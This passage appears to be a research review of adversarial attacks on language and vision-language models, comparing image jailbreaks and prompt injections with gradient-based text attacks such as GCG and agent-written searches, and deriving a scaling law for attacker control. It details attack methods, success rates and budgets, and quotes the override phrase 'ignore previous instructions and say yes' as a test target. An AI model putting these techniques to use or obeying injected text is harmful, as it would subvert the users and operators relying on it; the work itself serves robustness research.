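| Unaltered image | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| ε = 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| ε = 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| ε = 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| No limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| 32 text tokens | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

Only the figure for disinformation with no limit is close to 100%, and the model often complied even without an attack. Success mostly rises with the budget, but it falls in two columns between 32/255 and 64/255. The figures in the last column are all multiples of one thirtieth, which fits three instructions with ten replies each, so the drop from 73.3% to 53.3% would be six replies. On a larger set of 1,225 prompts designed to draw out toxic text, the share of toxic replies rose from 34.8% with the unaltered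 image to 53.6% at 16/255 and 67.2% at 64/255. Removing the limit did not raise it further (66.0%).

The text attack took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack and did worse in most comparisons. It used the method from AutoPrompt, which did far worse than GCG in a comparison by Zou and colleagues. A stronger search might therefore have narrowed the difference, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge.

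Even on a single model, the budget an attacker needs depends heavily on the goal. Bailey and colleagues tried to make LLaVA answer every question as if the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. They tested this on 20 questions, such as which river runs beside the tower. At ε = 16/255, only 10% of the answers fitted the false story. Other images with the same budget made the model output the exact target sentence 99% of the time and a working email command 90% of the time. The Eiffel Tower attack succeeded 40% of the time at 32/255, 70% at 64/255 and 85% with no limit. Telling the model in text that the tower had moved worked 100% of the time.

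Success rates can also stop rising because of how the attacker runs the search. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) tried to make Qwen3-VL mistake one object for another, such as a dog for a cat. An attack fully succeeded only if the model named the new object, confirmed that it was there, and denied that the old one was. Their first attack took the familiar approach of forcing a target string, here the name of the new object. Its success rate levelled off at about 24% at 4/255 and stayed there up to 16/255. Their second attack moved each vector that the language model receives towards the corresponding vector from a real picture of the new object, without using the model's reply. It succeeded 38.2% of the time at 4/255 and 72% at 16/255.

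The ceiling on the first attack probably reflects the test more than the budget. The attacker optimised the image for a single question, "What is the main object in this image?", and stopped as soon as the model's most likely answer was the intended one. A larger ε cannot help once the search has stopped. Bailey and colleagues optimised over many requests, which forces an image to work more generally.

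Some models resist attack much better than others. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports attacks on four small models that tried to make each one respond as if it had seen a different, randomly chosen picture. At the larger budgets, the attack succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B. On Phi-3.5-Vision it succeeded about 2% of the time at every budget, and it isn't clear why.

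An attacker may not need exact gradients. Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, estimated the gradient by adding a random pattern to the image, subtracting the same pattern, and comparing the two losses. After 50,000 runs of MiniGPT-4, their results at 16/255 were within 12 percentage points of those of Qi and colleagues in all four categories. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4o judged the replies in one study and people did in the other. The method also needs the probability the model gives to the target text, which a chat window doesn't provide.

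### Disturbing an answer and planting an instruction

Papers often use "success" for different effects. An attack may force the model to output a short string, as in the experiment by Carlini and colleagues. It may only disturb the answer, making the model describe a photo of a dog as a jumble of text. Or it may plant something the attacker can use, such as a link the user might click or a command that other software will run. Planting is much harder than disturbing, because almost any wrong answer counts as a disturbance, while a web address with one wrong letter is useless.

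Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, measured disturbance and planting separately in the same replies. They first optimised an image so that several small open models would answer any of 60 everyday questions with a chosen phrase, such as "visit www.example.com". The image looked like noise, so they used a second network, AnyAttack, to turn it into a faint pattern that they could add to an ordinary photo or screenshot within a budget of 16/255. They did this for seven phrases and seven pictures, and collected 6,615 pairs of replies, one to the clean picture and one to the altered version.

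The wording changed noticeably in 66.4% of the pairs, and another language model judged 46.6% of the replies to be substantially or completely different. But only 50 replies, or 0.76%, contained anything related to the attacker's phrase, and 2 contained the phrase itself or something very close to it. In one of those 2, the user had asked the model to extract the text from a screenshot of code, but the model described a web browser and listed the attacker's address. No reply contained anything related to the phrase "ignore previous instructions and say yes".

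These figures understate what an attacker with a model's weights can do. AnyAttack was trained in advance, without reference to the chosen phrases, and Liu and Lao found that it tended to blur them. For example, an image meant to produce "tell me your card number" led a model to mention an account number on a bill. A third of the pairs also came from BLIP-2, whose replies never changed. Excluding BLIP-2, more than 99% of replies changed and about 1.1% contained a trace of the phrase.

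Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2 may owe its resistance to a module that compresses the whole image into 32 vectors. They also list other causes and did not test which was responsible. But Carlini and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both successfully attacked MiniGPT-4, which uses the same kind of module, by optimising images directly against it. It seems more likely that the pattern from AnyAttack didn't suit BLIP-2.

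Bailey and colleagues achieved 90% success with the email command, which shows that direct attacks can plant usable commands. Each image took up to 12 hours to optimise on a powerful graphics processor, against a single model. *VisInject* is better evidence about how to measure success. In the same set of replies, disturbance was almost 90 times as common as injection, so counting every changed answer as a success could make an attack look far more useful than it is.

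### When a budget matters

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that most work on defences assumed the attacker must stay close to an original image, without naming a real threat that required it. They sorted attackers by how much freedom they have, from those who may make only changes that no person could detect to an input they didn't choose, to those who may submit anything. Most of their examples fall in between. Somebody who streams a boxing match illegally has to get past an automatic copyright check, but viewers will tolerate obvious cropping. An attacker who hides a command to a voice assistant in a television advert needs the sound to seem innocent, but it doesn't have to resemble any earlier recording.

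A user who jailbreaks a model with an image does not need to hide the changes to the image. Carlini and colleagues write that there is "no inherent reason" to keep the distortion small, and that they report the distortion only to show how easy the attack is. Qi and colleagues add that defences that assume small changes therefore do not apply to jailbreaks.

Somebody who buys an advert or puts a picture on their own web page is nearly as free. Nobody has an original to compare it with, so the picture only has to look normal enough that the website accepts it and people ignore it. The closest guide for this attacker is the results with no pixel limit, where Bailey and colleagues' images forced both the exact sentence and the email command 100% of the time.

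The advertiser is limited instead by how much of the screen they control. Bailey and colleagues tested this with square patches whose pixels the attacker could set freely. A 60 × 60 pixel patch in a fixed place, about 7% of the image, made the model output the exact sentence 95% of the time but the email command only 4% of the time. An 80 × 80 patch produced the command 79% of the time. When the patch could appear anywhere in the image, it had to cover about half the image to force the sentence reliably, and a patch of that size never produced the command.

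A small ε matters when the attacker alters a picture that other people know or will look at closely, such as a company's logo or a photo the attacker hopes the victim will pass on. However, Zhang and colleagues note that their figures assume the model receives the altered image exactly as saved, without compression or resizing. Bailey and colleagues found that images made with a larger ε held up better against added random noise. So an attacker who expects a website to process the picture may need a larger ε than the white-box figures suggest.

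## The view that text only looks safer because the search for text attacks is weak

In a 2023 study, Carlini and colleagues succeeded 100% of the time when they attacked models through images, but mostly failed when they used text alone. They argued that the programs used to search for text attacks were too weak to show whether a model was safe.

### The failed text attacks

Carlini and colleagues took sample chats between a person and an assistant from the Open Assistant dataset, cut each one off after a random number of turns, and tried to make the model reply with a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The attacker could change up to 30 tokens of the user's message, but not the marker that the chat program adds after it to open the model's turn. This makes the attack harder than in earlier work, where the attacker's tokens came directly before the target output.

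They tried two search methods, ARCA and GBDA. ARCA uses gradients to swap tokens, as GCG does, but it computes the gradient at several candidate tokens instead of only at the current one. GBDA is one of the two early relaxations that Zou and colleagues also tested. The table shows the percentage of attacks that produced the toxic phrase when the attacker's tokens came before the user's question and when they came after it.

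| Model | ARCA, before | GBDA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (no chat or safety training) | 67 | 12 | 84 | 16 |
| LLaMA (no safety training) | 2 | 1 | 61 | 10 |
| Vicuna (LLaMA with further training) | 6 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

On Vicuna, the highest success rates were 8% for ARCA and 1% for GBDA. Vicuna's extra training seems to explain part of this, since ARCA's rate fell from 61% on LLaMA to 8% on Vicuna when the tokens came after the question. But ARCA's rate on LLaMA also fell from 61% to 2% when the tokens moved in front of the question, and LLaMA had no safety training that could explain the drop. So a low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned to resist attacks.

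### Puzzles with known answers

When an attack fails, either no working text exists or the search missed it. To tell these apart, Carlini and colleagues tested the search on problems for which they already knew a working text.

They made the puzzles by putting short token sequences in front of snippets of Wikipedia text and recording which token GPT-2 wrote next. The earlier text can change this token. After "Barack", for example, a model almost always writes "Obama", but if the text before "Barack" is "The first name [", it is likely to write a closing bracket instead. When there were too many possible sequences to try them all, they tried a million at random. They chose snippets that allowed a few different continuations and made the rarest one the target, which about one sequence in a million produced. The search then had to find any sequence that produced this target by changing between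 2 and 20 tokens. Brute force had already found a solution to each puzzle, so any failure was due to the search.

ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles and GBDA solved 3.1%. When Carlini and colleagues gave both methods ten times as many tokens as the known answer used, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%.

These rates are low even compared with random guessing. A standard GCG run tests 256,000 texts. If one random sequence in a million solves a given puzzle, that many random guesses would solve about 23% of the puzzles. A search guided by gradients ought to do much better with a similar number of tries.

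This shows that a failed search is poor evidence that a model is robust, but not that a working text existed for each failed attack on Vicuna. The puzzles cover only GPT-2, because brute force takes too much computation on larger models, and they are hard by design. In the other experiment, the same ARCA made GPT-2 write toxic phrases 84% of the time. Carlini and colleagues reason that GPT-2 is easier to attack than a model with safety training, so a method that fails on GPT-2 is unlikely to work on such a model.

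They conjectured that a better text attack may be able to draw harmful output from a model that otherwise behaves well, for two reasons. Their images had shown that some input vectors make these models misbehave, and their puzzles had shown that the search misses texts that work. The first reason is weaker, because text can supply only the vectors in the token table, and a harmful input can exist among all possible vectors without one existing among those.

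Their abstract also makes a more ambitious form of the conjecture, that better attacks might achieve over text-only models "this same level of adversarial control" that they had with images. Later work has confirmed the modest form much more clearly.

### The first test

Zou and colleagues, a group that included Carlini and Nasr, published GCG a month later, in July 2023. GCG got Vicuna to answer 99 of 100 harmful requests and Llama-2 to answer 56 of 100. The group also searched for one suffix that would work for 25 requests at once. On 100 other requests, that suffix succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 84% on Llama-2.

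GCG was also far better than ARCA at forcing a model to output exact text. Its 88% success rate on Vicuna was for strings averaging 16 tokens, while ARCA reached 8% on targets of at most three tokens. The tests differed in that GCG's let the attacker write the whole user message, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

Better search is only part of the reason the jailbreaks worked, though. In the same experiment, AutoPrompt, a 2020 method, got Vicuna to answer 95% of the harmful requests. It could do so because Zou and colleagues had it aim for an opening line that agrees to the request, which is an easier target than a toxic phrase. On Llama-2, which is harder to jailbreak, AutoPrompt reached only 45%.

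GCG changes little in the older methods, and Zou and colleagues suspect that nobody made these changes earlier because researchers had been working on a different problem. Most text attacks aimed to fool classifiers, like those that sort reviews into positive and negative. Such an attack counts only if the altered text still means the same to a reader, so researchers had little use for a method that produced gibberish. This fits the view that text attacks were behind because few people had tried to build strong ones.

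### How far the gradient misleads the search

GCG left a lot of room for improvement. It tests 512 swaps at each step because the gradient isn't accurate enough to identify the best one. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, point out that with accurate gradients the attacker could take the top-ranked swap without testing any.

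Li, Guo and colleagues compare the token gradient to the gradients that an attacker computes on a substitute model when the target's weights are private. They adapted to text two of the methods that researchers use to make such gradients more useful for attacking image classifiers.

One way to strengthen the search is to reduce part of the gradient. Each block of a language model computes an update and adds it to the vectors it received, so the gradient travels backwards along two routes, one through the block's computation and one straight past it. Li, Guo and colleagues found that in most blocks the two gradients point in partly opposite directions and so weaken each other. When they changed a random token in an adversarial prompt and passed the effect along one route at a time, the loss changed much more through the straight route. Halving the gradient that comes through each block's computation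 raised the share of attacks in which Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the exact target string from 54% to 72%. Reducing the gradient on the straight route instead lowered that share to 0%.

The second correction replaces the gradient at one token position in a middle layer with the direction in which the search has already moved the vector there. This correction alone raised exact matches to 70%. When Li, Guo and colleagues copied the image version of the method and applied it to every position, the rate fell to 44%, so not every idea from image attacks works on text.

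The two corrections together reached 87%. The table compares them with GCG at its default settings and with a reduced version that tests only 20 swaps per step. A judge model classified each reply as harmful or not.

| Search | Llama-2 7B: exact match | 7B: harmful reply | 7B: time | Llama-2 13B: exact match | 13B: harmful reply | 13B: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, default | 60% | 44% | 85 min | 58% | 40% | 170 min |
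| GCG, 20 swaps per step | 54% | 38% | 3 min | 37% | 33% | 6 min |
| 20 swaps per step, both corrections | 87% | 68% | 3 min | 62% | 52% | 6 min |

The 54% therefore comes from a search deliberately limited in compute, and for the smaller model it is fairer to compare against the 60% that GCG reaches at full strength. The corrected search scored 27 percentage points above that 60% and took about 4% as long.

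GCG's results also vary widely from run to run. Li, Guo and colleagues ran it ten times on Llama-2-7B-Chat, each time looking for a single suffix that would work for many requests, and tested each suffix on 510 new requests. The best suffix worked on 55.8% of them and the worst on 0.4%. All ten runs attacked the same model, so the worst run had missed a suffix that worked more than a hundred times as often. Like the GPT-2 puzzles, this is evidence that the search misses attacks that exist, here on a model with safety training and without using brute force to find them. With both corrections, the ten runs ranged from 35.2% to 86.9%.

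Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* that GCG also wastes effort on the wrong positions. It randomly chooses which position in the suffix to change, but over 1,000 steps, the swaps that lowered the loss the most usually replaced tokens whose own slope was positive. A positive slope means that removing the token should lower the loss, but GCG ignores it. Li, Hao and colleagues limited the search to those positions and changed several of them at once. The search ran up to 1.5 times as fast, and the share of harmful requests that Llama-2 answered rose from 54% to 74%.

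Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, tested the gradient's ranking of tokens in feature visualisation, where researchers look for the text that most strongly activates one feature inside a model to learn what the feature represents. They replayed saved GCG runs for 50 features of Gemma 2 2B, drew new swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, and recorded the rank of every swap that helped. Tokens near the bottom of those 1,024 were nearly as likely to help as tokens near the top.

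But the size of the improvement depended on rank, and the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, better-ranked tokens also helped more often. So the gradient is informative, but an attacker must test many swaps to benefit from it. Some helpful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, ranked at the very bottom.

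This result may not fully apply to attacks. A feature can respond to one specific word and little else, so its gradient provides less useful information than the gradient for a target string. Still, the result agrees with a jailbreak study by Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, which found that ranking swaps by slope is only slightly better than chance.

### A 100% text attack

*Claudini* (March 2026) describes AI agents that wrote and tested new search algorithms for text attacks. One experiment used these algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model whose input has a trusted part for the user's instructions and an untrusted part for everything else. The model's developers trained it on attacked inputs so that it would ignore instructions in the untrusted part.

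Each test put one of 50 ordinary instructions in the trusted part and the attacker's text, which included 20 optimised tokens, in the untrusted part. The attack succeeded if the model wrote "Hacked" instead of doing what the user had asked. The best earlier method, with automatically tuned settings, succeeded 82% of the time. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 each wrote an algorithm that succeeded 100% of the time. On an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, the best agent-written algorithm succeeded 92% of the time.

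The agents had developed these algorithms on other, smaller models and for a different task, so the algorithms were not simply exploiting a quirk of Meta-SecAlign. The text attacks available in 2023 mostly failed even against models that nobody had trained to resist them, but three years later a text attack succeeded every time against a model that had been trained to resist such attacks.

### What the 100% leaves open

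The model had to write only one word. The 2023 image attacks with a 100% success rate also targeted a short phrase, so comparing the two results is reasonably fair. But Bailey and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA write a full email command. Their images succeeded, while a GCG suffix never did. *Claudini* contains no such injection test, so it doesn't show whether better search would close that larger gap.

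The attacker may also have known more than a real one would. The loss that the search minimises depends on the model's whole input, including the user's instruction, which suggests that the search ran separately for each of the 50 instructions. If so, the attacker knew in advance what the user would ask, which someone who plants text on a web page usually doesn't know.

The amount of computing looks like a more serious objection. Each attack on the 70-billion-parameter model could use $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. However, most of that number comes from the size of the model. *Claudini* counts $2N$ operations per token for a forward run of a model with $N$ parameters, and $4N$ for a backward run. If the input and output together are 100 tokens long, one forward run takes

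$$2 \times (7\times 10^{10}) \times 100 = 1.4\times 10^{13}$$

operations, and the whole budget pays for about 71,000 runs. A standard GCG run tests 256,000 texts, so the agents' algorithms had less than a third of that. The attacks on the smaller model had a budget of $10^{17}$, which pays for a similar number of runs. A graphics processor that sustains $3\times 10^{14}$ operations per second would get through the larger budget in just under an hour.

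The same formula gives a rough estimate of the compute an image attack on a model of this size would need. Suppose the image adds 256 vectors to the 100 tokens, and the attacker takes 500 steps of projected gradient descent, the most that Carlini and colleagues allowed. Each step needs a forward and a backward run, so the total is about $7.5\times 10^{16}$ operations, not counting the image encoder. That is about a thirteenth of the total for the text attack. An attacker who needs 5,000 steps, as Qi and colleagues used to jailbreak MiniGPT-4, would use almost as many operations as the text attack. So when the target is a single word, a text attack seems to need between about the same compute as an image attack and ten or so times more.

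### Larger and tougher models

Text attacks tend to work less well on larger models. For example, Soft-GCG's success fell to zero on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* that GCG's success fell with size across models of 0.5, 1 and 20 billion parameters. If this trend holds, text attacks on the largest models could remain impractical even as search improves.

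Neither result isolates the effect of model size. The three models that Tan and colleagues attacked come from Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI, which train their models differently. Cakar and colleagues, who built Soft-GCG, used little computing power. They say that attackers could use longer suffixes and much longer runs against larger models, but that they chose not to try this because of safety concerns and a lack of computing power. A success rate of zero after a short search could be due to a robust model or a weak search.

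A more informative approach is to measure how quickly the attack's success rate rises as the attacker uses more computing. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) does this for GCG on Pythia, a family of models of many sizes, and measures the attacker's computing as a fraction of the computing used to train the model. On four tasks, including classifying film reviews and spam, extra computing generally helped the attacker less against larger models. On two others, matching a password and comparing word lengths, model size made almost no difference. These were mostly attacks on classification, so they are only indirect evidence about forcing a chatbot to write something.

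Other evidence suggests that a stronger search removes much of the advantage of size. In the table above, the cut-down GCG matched the target on 54% of attempts against the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 37% against the 13-billion version. With GCG's default settings, the rates were almost equal, at 60% and 58%. The corrected search fits this pattern less well, with 87% on the smaller model and 62% on the larger, but it had only a few minutes on each. In the injection experiment, the agents' algorithms did slightly better on the 70-billion-parameter model than on the 8-billion one, with about the same number of runs.

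Training a model to resist attacks also makes the attacks need more computation. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) tests defences on a deliberately simple goal, stopping a model from ever writing the word "purple". After further training, including adversarial training, GCG could still find suffixes that worked, but it needed longer suffixes, more steps and sometimes a starting text written by hand. Each suffix took an average of 12 hours to find on a single A100 graphics processor.

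### A gap in cost

If Carlini and colleagues are right, text is safer than images only because text attacks take more computation, and the difference should shrink as the search improves. So far, the computation needed has fallen quickly. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two gradient corrections did better in 3 minutes than GCG did in 85. The agents then beat the best earlier methods within the same computing budget, and other researchers can rerun similar agents whenever a better model comes out.

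The difference need not shrink steadily, because developers also make their models larger and train them against known attacks, and both can make text attacks harder. A defender who only has to make an attack take more effort than it is worth might keep text fairly safe for a long time, even if a working suffix always exists.

Better search only helps if a working attack text exists. Researchers keep finding texts that jailbreak models or force a single word, but nobody has shown that a 32-token suffix can make LLaVA write the email command. If no such suffix exists, images will keep their advantage for that goal however good the search becomes, and the reason must be how much of the model's input the attacker controls.

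## The view that pixels and samples give the attacker more to control

If no 32-token suffix can make LLaVA write the email command, that may be because 32 tokens can't carry enough information to dictate it. Fort argued in December 2023 that such limits are general, and that an attack works when the attacker controls enough of the input relative to the amount of output they want to dictate.

### Earlier theory about the size of the input

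The idea comes from work on image classifiers. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, the damage $\varepsilon m n$ grows in proportion to the number of input values $n$ if the average weight $m$ stays the same.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that $m$ depends on $n$. Designers start training with smaller weights when a neuron has more inputs, to keep its output at a steady size, so the average weight shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the damage grows like $\sqrt{n}$. They proved this for a broad class of untrained networks, then tested it on trained ones. They enlarged 32 × 32 photos to as much as 256 × 256 by copying pixels, and trained a network on each size. Vulnerability still grew with $\sqrt{n}$. The largest pictures have 64 times as many values as the originals, so the same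 ε should move the loss about eight times as far. Copying pixels adds no detail, so the extra vulnerability came only from the extra numbers the attacker could change.

When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained the networks on attacked images, the link between image size and vulnerability weakened. With strong enough training of this kind, the link disappeared, but by then the networks had begun to lose accuracy.

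In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) kept the image the same size and let the attacker change only a random share of its values. When each value could change by at most ε, the success of projected gradient descent depended almost entirely on ε multiplied by that share. An attacker who can change only a tenth of the values therefore needs about ten times the ε to succeed as often.

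This rule doesn't seem to carry over to forcing a language model's output. By the rule, Bailey and colleagues' 60 × 60 patch, which covered about 7% of the image, should be about as effective as changing the whole image with ε = 18/255. But the patch produced the email command only 4% of the time, against 90% for whole images at 16/255. The patch was one compact block, whereas Godfrey and colleagues scattered the pixels they changed. They also counted any wrong label as a success, while an email command has to be exact.

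### Deriving the scaling law

The revised version of *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025) adds the size of the output to the theory. To make a photo classifier choose a particular one of 1,000 labels, the attacker has to determine about 10 bits of output, and may have 150,528 pixel values to do it with. In a language model, an experimenter can vary both how much input the attacker controls and how much output the attacker has to determine.

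The attacker controls the model's activations just after the embedding lookup at $a$ token positions. The activation at each position is a vector of $d$ numbers with $p$ bits each, so the attacker controls $a \, d \, p$ bits. The attacker wants the model to write a particular string of $t$ tokens. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens takes $\log_2 V$ bits, so specifying the string takes $t \log_2 V$ bits.

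Now suppose that the attacker needs $\chi$ bits of input to control one bit of output. Fort calls $\chi$ the attack resistance. The longest string the attacker can force, $t_{\max}$, then satisfies

$$\chi \, t_{\max} \log_2 V = a \, d \, p ,$$

which gives

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a, \qquad \kappa = \frac{d\,p}{\chi \log_2 V}, \qquad \chi = \frac{d\,p}{\kappa \log_2 V}.$$

The attack multiplier $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that one position's activations can control. The derivation doesn't give its value, so Fort measured $\kappa$ and calculated $\chi$ from it.

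Pythia-70M, a small open language model with 70 million parameters, has $d = 512$ and $p = 16$, so the vector at each position has 8,192 bits. (The paper prints the number of possible vectors as $2^{2048}$, but $2^{512 \times 16}$ is $2^{8192}$.) The vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, so choosing a token gives the attacker about 15.6 bits. By this count, an attacker who sets the vector has about 525 times as much control as one who picks the token.

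### What the experiments found

Fort filled both the context and the target string with random tokens so that the model's knowledge of language couldn't help the attack. Gradient descent then adjusted the vectors for 300 steps, with no limit on how far they could move. The score was the share of target tokens the model got right, and $t_{\max}$ was the target length at which the average score fell to 50%.

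On Pythia-70M, $t_{\max}$ was about 25 tokens with one position, 53 with two, 103 with four, 187 with eight and 346 with sixteen. That is close to a straight line, and the fitted $\kappa$ is 24.2. The resistance is then

$$\chi = \frac{8{,}192}{24.2 \times 15.6} \approx 21.7 .$$

Because of the scoring rule, a $\kappa$ of 24 means the model gets about half of a 24-token string right, so one position determines closer to 12 tokens.

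The law also held when Fort required one set of changes to produce different strings in several contexts. Each string should then be shorter in proportion to the number of contexts, and $t_{\max}$ fell from about 25 tokens with one context to 12 with two and 5 with four. Up to about 100 tokens of unrelated text between the attack and the target made no difference. With 2,000 tokens in between, the attack was weaker, but one position still controlled about 8 output tokens.

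| Model | Parameters | Numbers per position ($d$) | Output tokens per position ($\kappa$) | Resistance ($\chi$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
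| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |

The abstract calls the resistance remarkably stable, between about 16 and 25. That roughly fits the Pythia models, but the full range is 15 to 49. Three of the models have vectors of 2,048 numbers, and their multipliers range from 43 to 128, so vector length predicts the attacker's control to within a factor of about three. Something else, perhaps training, accounts for the remaining variation.

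For comparison, Fort attacked Pythia-70M by replacing tokens. The search went through the first few positions of a 40-token context once, tried all 50,304 tokens at each position and kept the best. It had to replace about 12 tokens to force one chosen output token half the time, 17 to force two and 33 to force four. The average was about 8 input tokens for each output token, or a multiplier of 0.12. One position's activations therefore control about 200 times as much output as one token does.

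The token attack did better than the factor of 525 predicted from the bit counts. Its resistance is 8.3, against 21.7 for activations, so each bit of token choice is about 2.6 times as effective as a bit of activation. Fort finds this natural, since developers train models to read tokens, not arbitrary vectors. The 16 bits per activation number are also just a storage format, and the model probably doesn't use them all. If each number effectively carried about 6 bits, the two resistances would be equal. The comparison per bit is therefore uncertain, but the multipliers of 24.2 and 0.12 don't depend on it.

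### Tokenisation as a defence

If control over the output grows in proportion to control over the input, then tokenising text protects a model by removing most of the attacker's control. The 2023 preprint therefore described tokenisation as a very powerful defence. Fort dropped that sentence from the 2025 version, which presents the activation results as upper bounds on what an attacker can do.

Better search can't remove this kind of gap, because there are too few prompts. With sampling switched off, a model gives one fixed reply to each prompt, so the $V^a$ prompts of $a$ tokens can produce at most $V^a$ different replies, while there are $V^t$ possible strings of $t$ tokens. If the prompt is even one token shorter than the target, at most one target in 50,000 is reachable. To be able to force any exact string, an attacker therefore needs at least one input token per output token. A perfect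 search could improve on the greedy one about eightfold, but it would still fall well short of what an attacker can do with the activations.

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) found this limit with a stronger search in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*. They used GCG to look for the shortest prompt that makes a Pythia model write a given string, adding tokens when the search failed and removing one when it succeeded. GCG could make the model write the 100 strings they tried, each 3 to 17 random tokens long, but never with a prompt shorter than the string.

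The nearest thing to a replication of the activation result is a study of text compression. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one vector in front of a text and adjusted it until the model could reproduce 99% of the text's tokens correctly. With texts made of random dictionary words, one vector was enough for 65 tokens on Pythia-160M, 72 on Pythia-410M and 139 on Pythia-1.4B. Fort's figures for the same models are 36, 70 and 128, with a looser standard but a shorter optimisation and harder targets. Capacity again grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 32 vectors let Pythia-160M reproduce 2,016 tokens.

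### Small models and other objections

The models in the table are tiny by current standards, but Kuratov and colleagues also tested models up to Llama-3.1-8B, where a single vector was enough to reproduce 792 tokens of random words. Newer models also seem to give the attacker more control. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 316 tokens and Pythia-1.4B reproduced 139, although their vectors are the same length.

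The gap should widen as models grow. In the Llama family, the vectors lengthen from 2,048 numbers in the smallest model to 16,384 in the largest, while expanding a vocabulary from 50,000 to 128,000 tokens adds only 1.4 bits per token. On Llama-3.1-8B, one vector supplied about 4,500 bits of information about the random words, and an attacker would need about 270 tokens to supply as much. There is also little sign that size alone protects a model, since *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* reports that larger models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training.

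A more serious objection is that users don't send activations to a chatbot. Fort names two kinds of system where an attacker might control them. Some retrieval systems insert documents as vectors, though only whoever controls the retrieval pipeline can set those vectors directly. In models that accept images, the attacker sets only the pixels, and the encoder determines which vectors they can produce. A limit on pixel changes further restricts the attacker to vectors near those of the original picture. The measured multipliers are therefore an upper bound for image attacks, and the multipliers for real images could be far lower.

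The patch results are at least in the direction the law predicts, since the email command is a harder target than the sentence about malware.com and took a larger patch. By the same reasoning, a longer sound clip should give the attacker more to control. A direct test would be to make a model write random strings of increasing length from pixels alone, at a fixed ε, and record the length at which success falls to half.

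The token search was also weak because it visited each position only once, so 0.12 is a poor estimate of how much a text attack can control. With a 32-token GCG suffix, most of LLaVA's replies contained the sentence about malware.com, which is about a dozen tokens long, whereas a rate of 0.12 predicts control of only about four. Some of the difference must come from the targets, because an English sentence is easier to force than random tokens.

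Finally, an attacker can write more text. A web page or a long email may hold thousands of tokens, and Fort's law is linear for tokens too. Suppose that an image gives the attacker 32 freely chosen vectors, and that the Pythia-70M figures apply. Matching it with text would take about 6,500 tokens at the greedy rate, and at least about 800 with a perfect search. Either would fit in a long document, so the difficulty is again the computation the search requires. The greedy search runs the model 50,304 times per position, or about 325 million times for 6,500 positions.

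### How many bits an instruction needs

Random strings are the hardest targets, and no attacker wants one. Kuratov and colleagues found that the model's uncertainty about a text limits how much of it one vector can hold, and that length matters only because it adds to this uncertainty. On Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could hold 1,568 tokens from novels but only 792 tokens of random words. In bits, these amounts are nearly the same, about 4,900 and 4,500. The model can already predict much of a novel, so the vector has to supply less information per token.

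A few tokens are often enough to produce outputs that a model finds likely. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) reports that prompts of at most 10 tokens could steer a model to the correct next token of a Wikipedia passage more than 97% of the time. Schwarzschild and colleagues asked Llama-2 for a famous quote and found two extra tokens that made it recite a particular 16-word quotation. They also mention that the short prompt "count from 1 to 1000" produces thousands of tokens. These results are consistent with the counting argument, which only rules out reaching most strings with short prompts, because the strings people care about are a tiny and unusual minority.

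If the model follows instructions, an attacker can get even an arbitrary string without a search by including it in the prompt and asking the model to repeat it. Schwarzschild and colleagues raise this as a problem for defining memorisation, since a model that is good at repeating will output any string this way. The prompt needs only a few more tokens than the string, which is close to the limit of one input token per output token. Pythia models have no training in following instructions, so this method was barely available in Fort's test.

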